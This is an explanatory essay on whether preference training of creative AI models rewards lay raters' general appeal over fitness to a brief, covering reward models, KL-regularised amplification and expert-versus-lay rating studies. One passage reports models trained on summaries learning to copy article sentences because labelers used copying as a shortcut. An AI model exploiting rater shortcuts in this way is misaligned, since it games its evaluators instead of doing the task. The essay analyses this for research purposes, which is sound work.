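# Does preference training on creative work teach models to please lay raters or to meet the brief?

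## How models are trained on preferences for creative work

Preference training adjusts a generative model so that it produces more of what people chose when they compared its outputs. Developers apply it to models that write, draw and design, usually after a long first stage of learning from existing text or images. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code but not a poem, so developers ask people which of two poems is better. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on the method, uses this question in *Lecture 8* as an example of using preferences "when there is no right answer".

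Creative work normally starts from a brief, which states the task's purpose, audience and constraints and any content or style the work must have. A piece can please most people who see it and still be wrong for its brief. The people who compare outputs in preference training are often lay raters, without training or professional practice in writing or design, and they tend to decide quickly. Critics worry that their votes may reward general appeal (how much a piece pleases regardless of the brief) more than fitness to the brief (how well it serves the stated purpose, audience and constraints). They usually suspect that surface polish wins votes, because clean images, bright colour, fluent sentences and ornate wording all make work look finished at a glance.

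How far the worry is justified depends in part on the machinery between a rater's click and the model's later behaviour.

### Who compares what

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The contractors who judged the clips read a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per answer on average. A stated aim was to let non-experts teach the systems, and it succeeded. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which anyone can recognise on sight.

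Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a language model, and one of its tasks was slightly creative. The model continued excerpts from books by 24 tokens (words or parts of words), and labelers picked whichever of four continuations was most positive or most vividly descriptive. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. The labelers judged only style. For "coherence and topicality" the researchers relied on a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the labelers' choices gave little information about whether a continuation suited the passage before it. Agreement was also low on the sentiment task, where the researchers matched one another's choice about 60% of the time and the hired labelers' choice 38% of the time. Random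 picking would have matched 25% of the time.

The same experiments include an early case of a model trained towards a shortcut that labelers used. On news summaries, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and labelers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to judge whether a summary was accurate.

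Developers now buy comparisons from specialised vendors under detailed written instructions, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that covers practice up to 2026. A smaller contract may cost around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The raters do this work for a living, but they are not necessarily professional designers or novelists. Developers also collect comparisons from users, who are sometimes shown two answers in a chat product and asked which is better. Midjourney, like most image generators, offers several images for each prompt, and the company trains on the ones users select. According to Lambert, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind them. Outsiders can therefore seldom find out who rated the outputs or what instructions the raters had.

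Public voting is easier to inspect. The French government runs an arena where the public compares chatbots' answers, and *compar:IA* (2026), the report on its data, lists answer style as a source of bias that is hard to separate from genuine preference when prompts are open-ended. Most creative prompts are open-ended, so this problem applies to them. Response speed may also sway votes, independently of content.

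Raters told to put the brief first can still end up voting on appearance. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked raters to compare pairs of images on four criteria in strict order: prompt match, structural distortion, texture and aesthetic appeal. When both images match the prompt and neither is distorted, only texture and appeal can decide the vote. This is common with strong image models, so the label depends less on the prompt as the generator improves. The checks listed for the system's separate prompt-match reward model cover objects and their number, attributes such as colour and material, spatial relations, and poses, but not purpose or audience.

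One remedy is to label two qualities separately. Most earlier image datasets recorded a single overall preference, but the dataset behind *HPSv3++* (2026) has about 95,000 pairs labelled for how well the image follows the text and 117,000 labelled for aesthetic quality, on the ground that the two often conflict. Xu and colleagues instead replaced comparisons with scores from 1 to 5, because reward models trained on scores led to better-looking images with fewer artifacts.

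### From comparisons to a reward model

People are too slow to judge every output that a model generates during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a score r(x, y). The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

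If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning a comparison. An output that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted probabilities match raters' choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work the same way, with games instead of comparisons.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the trained model. Comparisons therefore carry no information about absolute quality, and two hopeless posters can produce the same label as two excellent ones.

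### From scores to behaviour

In the next step the generative model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the generative model towards higher scores. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives output y to prompt x, and p₀(y | x) for the same probability in the starting model. The aim of training is to

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

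KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty helps because a reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those on which developers fitted it, and a generator trained only to maximize the score drifts into incoherent text. The penalty also preserves some variety.

This objective has an exact solution:

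p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In words, each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1 (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"). Training is meant to reach this solution, but actual runs only approach it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe two consequences. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so when β is small, an output with a slightly higher reward than the others can take nearly all the probability. If two outputs have the same reward, training does not change their relative odds, whatever the value of β.

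Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, then adjusts those probabilities until they predict the raters' choices.

Direct optimisation and a separately fitted reward model have the same target only in theory. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that the reward implied by direct optimisation relies more on particular tokens and generalises less well to new cases than a separately fitted reward model does. This would be a reason to watch for stock phrases and favourite words in creative writing, although the analysis does not deal with creative writing specifically.

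### An illustration: the memorial poster

The numbers in this example are an illustration and come from no experiment. A brief asks for a plain, sober poster for a memorial service. Output A has a glowing sunset and gold lettering, and we may give it 3 points for general appeal and 1 for fitness to the brief. Output B is black type on white paper, with 1 point for appeal and 3 for fitness. Suppose that each rater's overall impression is a weighted sum:

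rating = w · appeal + (1 − w) · fitness

One group of raters gives appeal a weight of 0.7, and another gives it a weight of 0.3. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between the two ratings into a rate of choosing A.

| Raters | Rating of A | Rating of B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 on appeal | 2.4 | 1.6 | 69% |
| Weight 0.3 on appeal | 1.6 | 2.4 | 31% |
| 80% from the first group, 20% from the second | | | 61% |

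The first group need not be lay raters, or the second experts. Whether experts give the brief more weight is an empirical question, and the arithmetic does not depend on the answer.

A reward model that fits the mixed labels scores A, the sunset poster, about 0.46 points above the plain one, because that lead predicts 61 wins in 100. With β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.46 / 0.2 = 2.3, and exp(2.3) is about 10. If the starting model was equally likely to produce either poster, the trained model will produce the sunset about ten times as often as the plain one, even though raters preferred the sunset by only 61 to 39.

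The result is sensitive to β. At β = 1 the trained model would reproduce the raters' odds, and at β = 0.1 it would prefer the sunset by about 100 to 1. The result also depends on the starting model. One that made plain posters five times as often as sunsets would end up favoring the sunset by only 2 to 1. If all the labels came from the second group, the plain poster would win by about 55 to 1 at β = 0.2. The same training method can therefore move a model toward the brief or away from it, depending on the labels.

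The fitted reward does not show that there were two groups of raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that when standard preference learning pools raters who want different things, it ranks outputs by Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the alternatives. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users vote down information about a grant for low-income students.

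Pooled comparisons also lose much of the information about how strongly raters feel. If the second group in the poster example preferred B by 8 points instead of 0.8, perhaps because these raters knew the dead, the average rating would clearly favour the plain poster. But A would still win 55% of comparisons, because a rater who strongly prefers B has only one vote, and training would still favour the sunset by almost 3 to 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical scores by least squares would recover the average instead, which is an argument for scores that doesn't depend on how good the images look.

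Treating a rating as the sum of appeal and fitness is crude, but a similar model has empirical support. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models the reward as true usefulness plus a bonus for typical text, meaning text that is likely according to a model with no preference training. In 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset, where both answers had the same rating for correctness, the more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model was used to measure it. In the formula for the optimum, such a bonus raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than one, which makes common answers even more common. The effect is strongest where many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, because the bonus then decides which one is favored. Typicality is not the same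 as appeal, and correctness in a general assistant's answers is quite different from fitness to a creative brief, but the finding does establish that raters' overall verdicts can contain a component unrelated to how well the answer did its job.

### Why appeal may be easier to learn than fitness

In the poster example, the reward model accurately reproduced the raters' mixture of general appeal and fitness for the brief. A real reward model may do worse, because the two are unlikely to be equally easy to learn. The features that give an image general appeal are the same in every comparison. If raters like warm light and clean faces, then labels on wedding invitations, book covers and holiday adverts all reinforce those features. Fitness depends on the brief. Gold lettering suits a wedding but spoils a memorial, so over many briefs its contribution to fitness may average out to nothing. To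 score fitness, a reward model must work out from the brief what would serve it, then check the output against that. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, every comparison provides evidence about general appeal, but perhaps only a handful show what suits a memorial.

This hypothesis needs evidence, and there is a fair objection to it. Reward models start from large pretrained models, which already encode a lot about what memorials are like, so a few labels may be enough to make the score reflect that knowledge.

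Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that each pair of responses in a dataset usually appears with only one prompt. A reward model can therefore widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and so lower its training loss, while ignoring the prompt completely. They split the reward into a part that depends on the response alone and a part that depends on the prompt and response together, which roughly correspond to general appeal and fit to the brief. When they replaced the prompts in one strong reward model's training data with other prompts from the same data, the reward gaps between responses stayed centred on their original values. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics: deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting parts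 of the solution did. This second result is weaker support than it appears, because a worked solution reveals much of its question.

*Poolwise* (2026), however, finds that reward models score a response higher under its own prompt than under randomly drawn ones 94% to 97% of the time. Reward models therefore do take the prompt into account, but this is compatible with what Mao and colleagues found. When two responses to the same prompt are scored under a random one, both are off-topic and lose points. If they lose about the same number, the gap between their scores stays about the same. A reward model could reliably detect that a poster is for the wrong event and still be unable to tell which of two memorial posters is more fitting.

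*RMGAP* (2026) tests more directly whether reward models take the brief into account. Each test case has four responses in different styles and a prompt written to suit each one. In one case, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time. Three widely used reward models scored between 63% and 68% on the writing tasks, which is better than a model that ignored the prompt could do but far from reliable. A harder test would use cases like the memorial poster, where the style that fits the brief is also the one that most people like less. It would keep the same two posters, change the brief from a summer fair to a memorial, and check whether the reward model changes its preference.

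## What fitness to a brief means and how far professionals agree on it

When a brief changes from a summer fair to a memorial, the better of two posters may become the worse one. Only their fitness to the brief has changed, since their general appeal and surface polish stay the same.

Expert taste means the preferences of people trained in a field. A typographer can admire a poster's letter spacing without having read the brief, and that admiration has no bearing on whether the poster suits a memorial. Literal instruction-following is closer to fitness, because a brief contains instructions and a piece that breaks them usually fits badly. But a memorial poster can have the right name and date and the requested black border and still look like a bank advert. The items a rater can tick off are mostly constraints like these, and the rater has to use judgement to decide whether the dead man's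 family would find the poster respectful.

### Appropriate according to whom

Psychologists usually define creative work as both original and appropriate. Teresa Amabile (2012) wrote in *Componential Theory of Creativity* that an appropriate response must be "valuable, correct, feasible, or somehow fitting to a particular goal". In commissioned work, the brief sets the goal, so appropriateness comes close to fitness to the brief. But black type on white paper may be exactly right for a memorial and not at all original, so a rating of creativity is not the same as a rating of fitness.

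Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, point out that the definition doesn't say to whom a work must be novel and appropriate. Amabile had proposed an answer in 1982, the consensual assessment technique, which Cseh and Jeffries (2019) describe in *A Scattered CAT*. Researchers collect works that people made for the same or a similar task and give them to judges who know the field. The judges work alone, see the works in different random orders, and rate each one relative to the others. They get no training or criteria, and they don't need to know why one work strikes them as more creative than another, as Jeffries (2012) notes in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*. For a new kind of task, they also rate qualities such as technical execution and aesthetic appeal, so that researchers can check whether judges distinguish creativity from them. If the panel's reliability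 reaches about 0.70, researchers use the judges' consensus as the measure of creativity.

Agreement among a panel's members does not show that the panel is the right one to use. In one of Amabile's early studies, artists, art teachers and psychologists rated collages by 22 girls. Agreement within each group passed the 0.70 mark, with the art teachers at 0.88 and the psychologists at 0.73, but the artists' ratings correlated with the psychologists' at only 0.44.

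The 0.70 mark is also easier to reach than it sounds. If k judges' ratings correlate with one another at r on average, the standard formula for the reliability of their pooled rating is

reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Pooling enough people's ratings can make almost any panel look reliable. Ten judges reach a pooled reliability of 0.70 even when the average correlation between two judges is only 0.19. In a study by Kaufman, Baer and others, ten expert poets rated students' poems with a pooled reliability of 0.83, which implies an average correlation of about 0.33 between two poets. Their pooled score is fairly steady, but a single poet's vote would be a noisy training label. On the same poems, 106 students reached 0.94, but their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.22.

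Kaufman and Baer argue that experts' opinions should prevail when experts and non-experts disagree, because a field's experts settle what counts as creative in it. This can't be a general rule for judging fitness to a brief. They compare non-experts' film ratings to a poll of middle-school pupils, which wouldn't measure a film's quality but might help in choosing films to promote on the Disney Channel. If the brief is to choose such films, the pupils' ratings are direct evidence of fitness.

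### Four briefs

Suppose a carmaker wants a television advert that makes families consider its cheapest model. Kaufman and Baer use car adverts as an example of work with no obvious experts, and list advertising staff, manufacturers, network executives, prospective buyers and film-makers as possible judges. The brief narrows the choice. Its audience is families, so an advert that bores or confuses them has failed at part of its job, whatever a film-maker thinks of the camerawork. Lay satisfaction is therefore part of fitness here, but only part, since viewers can love an advert and forget the car. The lay raters also need to belong to the audience, which rules out, for example, a student with no children and no driving licence.

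A tenants' group wants a protest poster that looks as if angry people made it overnight on a photocopier. A balanced layout and pleasant colours normally win votes, but here they would spoil the poster by making it look like a notice from the landlord. The poster should look rough, but people must still be able to read the slogan from across the street, so ink smeared over the slogan would be a fault. Someone who compares two versions without reading the brief may well pick the cleaner one, and a trained designer could make that mistake as easily as a passer-by.

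Suppose a magazine wants a page of fiction in the manner of Henry James, whose long, heavily qualified sentences many readers find difficult. A rater who likes brisk prose will prefer the version that sounds less like James. A checklist does not help much, because a parody can also have long sentences and a drawing room. The judge has to know James's work. Kaufman and Baer stress that such knowledge is narrow, so an expert in haiku may not be the best judge of sonnets. An amateur who often rereads James might judge this page better than a prize-winning thriller writer.

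The last case is a professional who prefers work that the client did not ask for. For example, an employer wants a leaflet explaining a pension change to staff near retirement, and the designer's favourite draft is a striking abstract composition with very little text. This conflict is familiar in advertising agencies. *What Is Creative to Whom and Why?* (Koslow, Sasser and Riordan, 2003) reports a survey of 323 executives at the largest advertising offices in New York and Detroit about 912 campaigns. Account executives, who deal with the clients, tended to see an advert as more appropriate if it followed the client's strategy, while creatives, who write and design the adverts, tended to see it as more appropriate if it was artistic.

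The creatives still cared about the brief, however. They saw originality within a tight strategy as the most creative work of all, while account executives would often accept an artistic advert in place of a truly original one. Clients can also be wrong about what would serve them. Sasser, Koslow and Kilgour (2013), in *Matching creative agencies with results-driven marketers*, gathered reports on 1,125 campaigns from 408 agency staff, who felt that clients ask for creativity and then reject cutting-edge work. According to the paper, creatives lament that their most creative ideas never leave the agency. These are the agencies' accounts, and the creatives' fondness for a campaign doesn't show whether the client turned it down out of timidity or because it would not have sold the product.

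An expert's preference is therefore evidence that a work fits its brief only if the expert judged the work against that brief and knows the brief's subject.

### The worry as an argument

With these distinctions in place, the worry about preference training becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Lay and expert ratings of creative work differ systematically, and not just through random error.
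2. Training data carry mostly lay ratings.
3. Reward models learn the general appeal that comparisons share across briefs, and learn little about what fits each brief.
4. Training amplifies what the reward model has learned.

The conclusion is that trained models please lay raters at the expense of the brief.

The evidence for these premises is uneven. Kaufman and Baer report that expert and student ratings correlate at 0.22 for poems but 0.71 for short stories, so the gap between experts and lay people depends on the kind of work. Developers seldom publish who supplies their training data, so this is hard to check. Reward models can detect off-topic answers but are much less reliable at matching a style to a prompt. Amplification follows from the training objective, although its strength depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

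Given the premises about reward models and amplification, a model could miss its briefs even if lay people and experts agreed about everything. A reward model that learned only general appeal from experts' votes would still push the generator towards general appeal. The premises about lay raters add an explanation, that lay raters are at fault, and a remedy, hiring experts. The remedy works only if experts' votes follow fitness more closely than lay votes do, which is not one of the four premises. This is plausible for the page of Henry James if the experts have read him, but it may be false for the pension leaflet.

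### What 28 professionals agreed on

Hiring professionals would also do little good if they disagreed about which work fits the brief, since a reward model learns little from contradictory votes. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, June 2026) examines how far professionals agree about generated designs. Its 28 raters, from 13 countries, judged outputs for 93 prompts in five domains: landing pages, desktop apps, advert images, brand images and product videos. The prompts were lightly edited from professionals' own prompts and materials.

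Each prompt belonged to one of three phases of work. In ideation, a designer looks for a direction worth developing. In the mockup phase, the designer turns that direction into a concrete design. In refinement, the designer makes small corrections to nearly finished work. Four models competed in each domain, including Claude Opus 4.6 for web pages and GPT Image 1.5 for adverts.

Raters first compared the four outputs for each prompt in all six possible pairs, choosing the one they preferred in each. They had no rubric for this step, but the prompt and any reference images stayed on screen. They then scored each output from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence (how faithful it is to the prompt), usability (how well it functions "in the context of the prompt and campaign") and visual appeal (how interesting, cohesive and polished it looks). Hopkins and colleagues count 5,940 pairwise judgements, 5,940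 ratings and 3,675 written comments, or roughly 15,000 judgements in all, but the data release they describe contains only 3,174 pairwise judgements.

None of the scales quite measures fitness to the brief. Prompt adherence is close to literal instruction-following, and visual appeal combines general appeal with surface polish. Usability comes closest, because a rater has to think about what the campaign is for.

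Hopkins and colleagues distinguish convergence, where professionals apply shared and checkable standards, from divergence, where several judgements can be valid at once. They expected professionals to agree most on adherence and least on appeal. Their main measure of agreement is Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the outputs identically. W overstates agreement when there are few raters. Five people ranking at random would average 0.2. The study design specifies five raters for each domain, in which case the average correlation between two raters' rankings is (5W − 1) / 4 if there are no ties. The table applies this conversion to the published values.

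| Phase | Advert images: W | Implied correlation | Landing pages: W | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.484 | 0.36 |
| Mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.12 |
| Refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.333 | 0.17 |

For advert images, raters agreed more as the work neared completion. Their comments narrowed to things they could check, such as typography, which rose from 3% of mentions in ideation to about 34% in refinement. For landing pages, agreement fell after ideation. By refinement, all four models made pages that worked, with average scores between 3.9 and 4.4, and raters increasingly cited personal preference for their choices.

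Hopkins and colleagues attribute the low agreement on good landing pages to differences in taste. The raters' comments support this, but if four pages are about equally good, raters with identical standards will also rank them differently because of small errors. The four models' landing pages did not differ significantly in their ratings in either mockup or refinement. To distinguish taste from error, the same people would have to rate the same pages more than once.

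Hopkins and colleagues found that agreement was "consistently higher" on prompt adherence than on visual appeal. This is their most relevant result for briefs, but they tabulate no agreement statistics for the separate scales, so the size of the difference is unclear. In several older experiments reviewed by Koslow and colleagues, judges agreed more about whether work was original than about whether it was appropriate. The findings seem to conflict, but both can be true, because it is much easier to judge whether an advert includes the headline the client asked for than whether the campaign is right for the client. Professionals could agree about the headline and still disagree about the campaign. Agreement on adherence would then be weak evidence of agreement on fitness.

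Usability might have filled that gap, but by the refinement stage its scores correlated with visual appeal at 0.82. This could be because attractive work serves a campaign better, or because good looks swayed the professionals' judgment of whether the work would function.

The choices themselves give more reason to think that professionals attend to the brief. In the ideation phase for advert images, GPT Image 1.5 had the lowest average score for visual appeal (2.93) but the highest for prompt adherence (3.50), and it won the most comparisons (58%). In refinement, Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 were almost equal on adherence (4.00 and 4.03), but Seedream was well ahead on appeal (3.90 to 2.97) and also on usability. Seedream won 58% of its comparisons and Gemini 39%. Hopkins and colleagues infer from the written comments that professionals loosely require an output to be usable first, then rank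 the usable ones by adherence, and use appeal to decide close contests. So when several outputs follow the brief, even a conscientious professional chooses largely on looks. The raters of image pairs who were told to put prompt match first were in much the same position.

The product videos show how fitness changes with the task. Veo 3.1 won 61% of its comparisons in ideation, where raters wanted new directions. In refinement it won 39%, and raters complained that it introduced new elements when the prompt asked for specific edits. Its average adherence score fell from 3.81 to 2.78. A single ranking of video models would not show this reversal.

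### How much weight the benchmark can bear

With so few raters per domain, one designer with unusual views can shift the figures noticeably. Hopkins and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They give 60 values, one for each model in each domain and phase. The median is about 0.14, and 12 are negative. Only one value, 0.77, is above 0.67, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

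These values make agreement look weaker than it is, because each covers the outputs of a single model and measures whether raters agree on which of those outputs are better. If the outputs are all about equally good, alpha falls towards zero even when every rater admires them. Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons for landing pages in ideation, yet its alpha there was −0.06. The professionals agreed that its pages beat those of other models, but not on which of its pages were best.

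The study had no lay raters, which is a more serious gap for the argument about them. It cannot establish whether professionals agree with one another more than lay people would or pay more attention to the prompt.

The authors also have a commercial interest, because they work at Contra, the freelancer marketplace that supplied the raters. Contra Labs' *Creative Human Data* offers AI companies feedback from the same network for training models, and advertises it as "expert input, not crowd labor". Low agreement between raters would normally count against a product like this, but it becomes a selling point if professional disagreement is valuable information about taste. That is a reason to look for independent evidence that such disagreement is more than error.

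### Taste or error

Much of the disagreement about art is stable personal taste. If disagreement is taste rather than error, a person's past ratings should predict that person's later ratings better than the crowd's average does. Higashi (2026) tested this in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, using ten existing public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The largest art dataset has aesthetic ratings of 11,723 artworks, and the analysis used 553 of its raters. Predictions that ignored individual differences correlated with a person's actual ratings at 0.43, and the correlation rose to 0.55 when the model also had 100 ratings from that person.

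That model assumed that everyone likes the same qualities and differs only in how strongly. Allowing people to prefer the opposite of what most others prefer raised the correlation further, to 0.575. Most of the variation in preference was between abstract and figurative art. Raters as a whole leaned towards figurative work, but 28% leaned towards abstract work. Preferences were spread continuously around a single peak, with one tail crossing the midpoint, so the 28% were not a separate group. Higashi detected no such reversals in ratings of faces.

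This matters more for preference training than ordinary noise does, because more votes will average out random errors but will not make a pooled reward model right for the 28%. When two pictures differ mainly in how abstract they are, the model will still give a higher score to the one these people like less.

The 28% does not generalize to all raters of art, since 129 university students in Japan and China differed from one another much less when they rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Personal information improved the predictions by 0.03, compared with 0.12 in the first sample, and 3.1% of raters had overall preferences that ran against the group's, compared with 9.6%. Culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale might explain the difference, but two samples are too few to tell. The whole study also reanalyzes existing data without preregistration. Still, the comparison suggests that agreement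 among one marketplace's freelancers may not be typical of professionals elsewhere.

Choosing raters by background may not sort them by taste either. In the larger art sample, the profile the model built from a person's ratings predicted a liking for abstract art very well, but gave no information about how interested in art they said they were. This does not rule out a difference between experts and lay people, because interest in art is not the same as training. The raters also scored aesthetic value without a brief. Given one, someone who loves abstract painting might still agree with everyone else that the cover of a school's anniversary brochure should show the school.

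## Where expert and lay readers disagree about generated writing

The worry about preference training starts from the premise that lay and expert ratings differ systematically. Psychologists tested this premise on students' writing well before language models could write a readable story.

### Poems and stories by students

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, collected 205 short science-fiction poems modelled on haiku, which college students had written in about ten minutes each. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6, working alone and without criteria. The two panels' ratings had a correlation of 0.22, so each panel's ratings account for about 5% of the variation in the other's. The students gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 to the poets' 3.09, but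 this doesn't explain the low correlation, because adding a point to every rating leaves the order of the poems unchanged.

A year later, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, reported the same comparison for 203 stories, again written by students in ten minutes. The experts this time were ten published writers who were used to reading student fiction. Expert and lay ratings had a correlation of 0.71, which means they shared about half of their variation.

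Kaufman and colleagues suggest that lay readers agree with experts more about stories than about poems because most people read some fiction, while few read poetry. A smaller study that Kaufman and Baer review fits this explanation. Gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing rated 28 poems, and their ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of a mixed panel of writers, teachers and psychologists. The explanation fits films less well. Students know films at least as well as they know short stories, yet when 129 of them rated 680 films, their scores correlated with professional critics' at only 0.43. Scores from websites where film fans vote correlated more strongly with both groups, at 0.65 with the students and 0.72 with the critics.

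The stories may also have varied more than the poems in basic competence, which anyone can see. The experts' average scores for the stories were spread about twice as widely as the poets' scores for the poems. With only one set of stories and one set of poems, the studies cannot separate this explanation from familiarity.

Both studies examined creativity, but neither tested whether a piece met its brief. They show that expert and lay raters can differ a great deal, but not which group is better at judging whether a piece meets its brief.

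### Imitating a named author

In an experiment reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people and language models to write up to 450 words in the style and voice of one of 50 well-known authors, among them Alice Munro, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The brief included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. Five doctoral students in English literature helped prepare these materials.

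The human competitors were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three of them wrote for each author, producing 150 excerpts in total. The researchers paired each one with an excerpt that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the same brief.

Two groups then judged the pairs without knowing who had written what. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college graduates with no special training in literature, recruited through an online research platform. Three experts and about twenty lay readers judged each pair. Including a later set of 90 pairs, the two groups made 10,920 judgements, 1,440 of them by experts.

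Readers answered one of two questions. For writing quality, they saw only the two excerpts and chose the better-written one. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt that better captured that author's style and voice. The fidelity question therefore measures how well an excerpt met the stylistic part of the brief, though no question checked the required content. The quality question measures general preference, because those readers didn't know which author the excerpts were meant to resemble.

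Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI excerpt 60% of the time, the odds of their choosing it are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the odds of their choosing the human excerpt are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human excerpt.

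This measure makes a preference between two options look stronger than it is. Every vote that one excerpt gains is a vote that the other loses, so if p is the share of choices that go to the AI excerpt,

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The experts' ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted text corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt 27% of the time. That is a preference of a little under three to one for the human excerpts, though the ratio could be misread as nearly eight to one. The table therefore gives both ratios and percentages. The percentages for prompted models come from the formula, and those for fine-tuned models are the published win rates, which the formula reproduces.

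| | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models, fidelity | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the models had only the brief to work from, experts rejected their prose on both fidelity to the author and writing quality. General readers had no significant preference on fidelity, but they thought the AI excerpts were better written. If the experts are right about which excerpts captured the author, general readers tended to prefer the writing quality of the text that fitted the brief less well, which is what critics of preference training fear.

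The general readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. These readers still preferred the AI excerpts, even though they gave their choices much more attention than many preference votes receive.

Lay readers' answers did change with the question, though. When they could see the original author's passage, they no longer preferred the AI excerpts. They may have noticed that prose they would otherwise have liked was wrong for Munro or Rushdie, or they may have found the comparison too hard and guessed. An average of 51% is consistent with both explanations.

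The experts' verdict is the better evidence about likeness to the author, which was what this brief asked for. They had the original passage for comparison, and writing programmes try to teach students to pick up an author's voice from such a passage. But the experts' dislike of a passage may have influenced how faithful they judged it to be. And if a publisher's brief is to satisfy readers who enjoy a famous author without studying the sentences, those readers' inability to see a difference would matter.

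### Agreement and clichés

The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.58 on fidelity and 0.41 on quality for the experts, but 0.10 on fidelity and 0.08 on quality for the general readers. The quality values imply that two experts judging the same pair made the same choice about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55% of the time. Professional designers comparing generated adverts and landing pages often agreed only weakly, so the figure for these writers isn't typical of all experts. The writers probably agreed more because they had similar training and saw many of the contests as lopsided.

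To find out what put the experts off, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones. The higher an excerpt's score, the less likely the experts were to choose it. This adds little to the finding that experts preferred human text, because the detector is nearly always right and its score therefore mostly reflects who wrote each excerpt. On fidelity, a full step up the detector's scale cut the odds of an expert choosing an excerpt by a factor of 6.3, almost exactly the size of the experts' overall preference for human text on that question.

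The researchers estimated that the density of clichés in the text accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. Three features of style, including clichés, together accounted for 25.4%. Clichés were therefore part of what the experts objected to, but about three-quarters of the link came from something the researchers did not measure.

General readers did not mark down text that the detector recognised, but that does not necessarily mean they liked clichés. They may have enjoyed other things about the prose, such as its clarity, and not minded the stock phrases.

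### After training on the author's books

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers kept the same brief but changed the model. They bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happens in each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it further to produce the author's passages from their descriptions. They excluded the passages that the human writers had been asked to emulate, and checked that the models did not reproduce their training text word for word.

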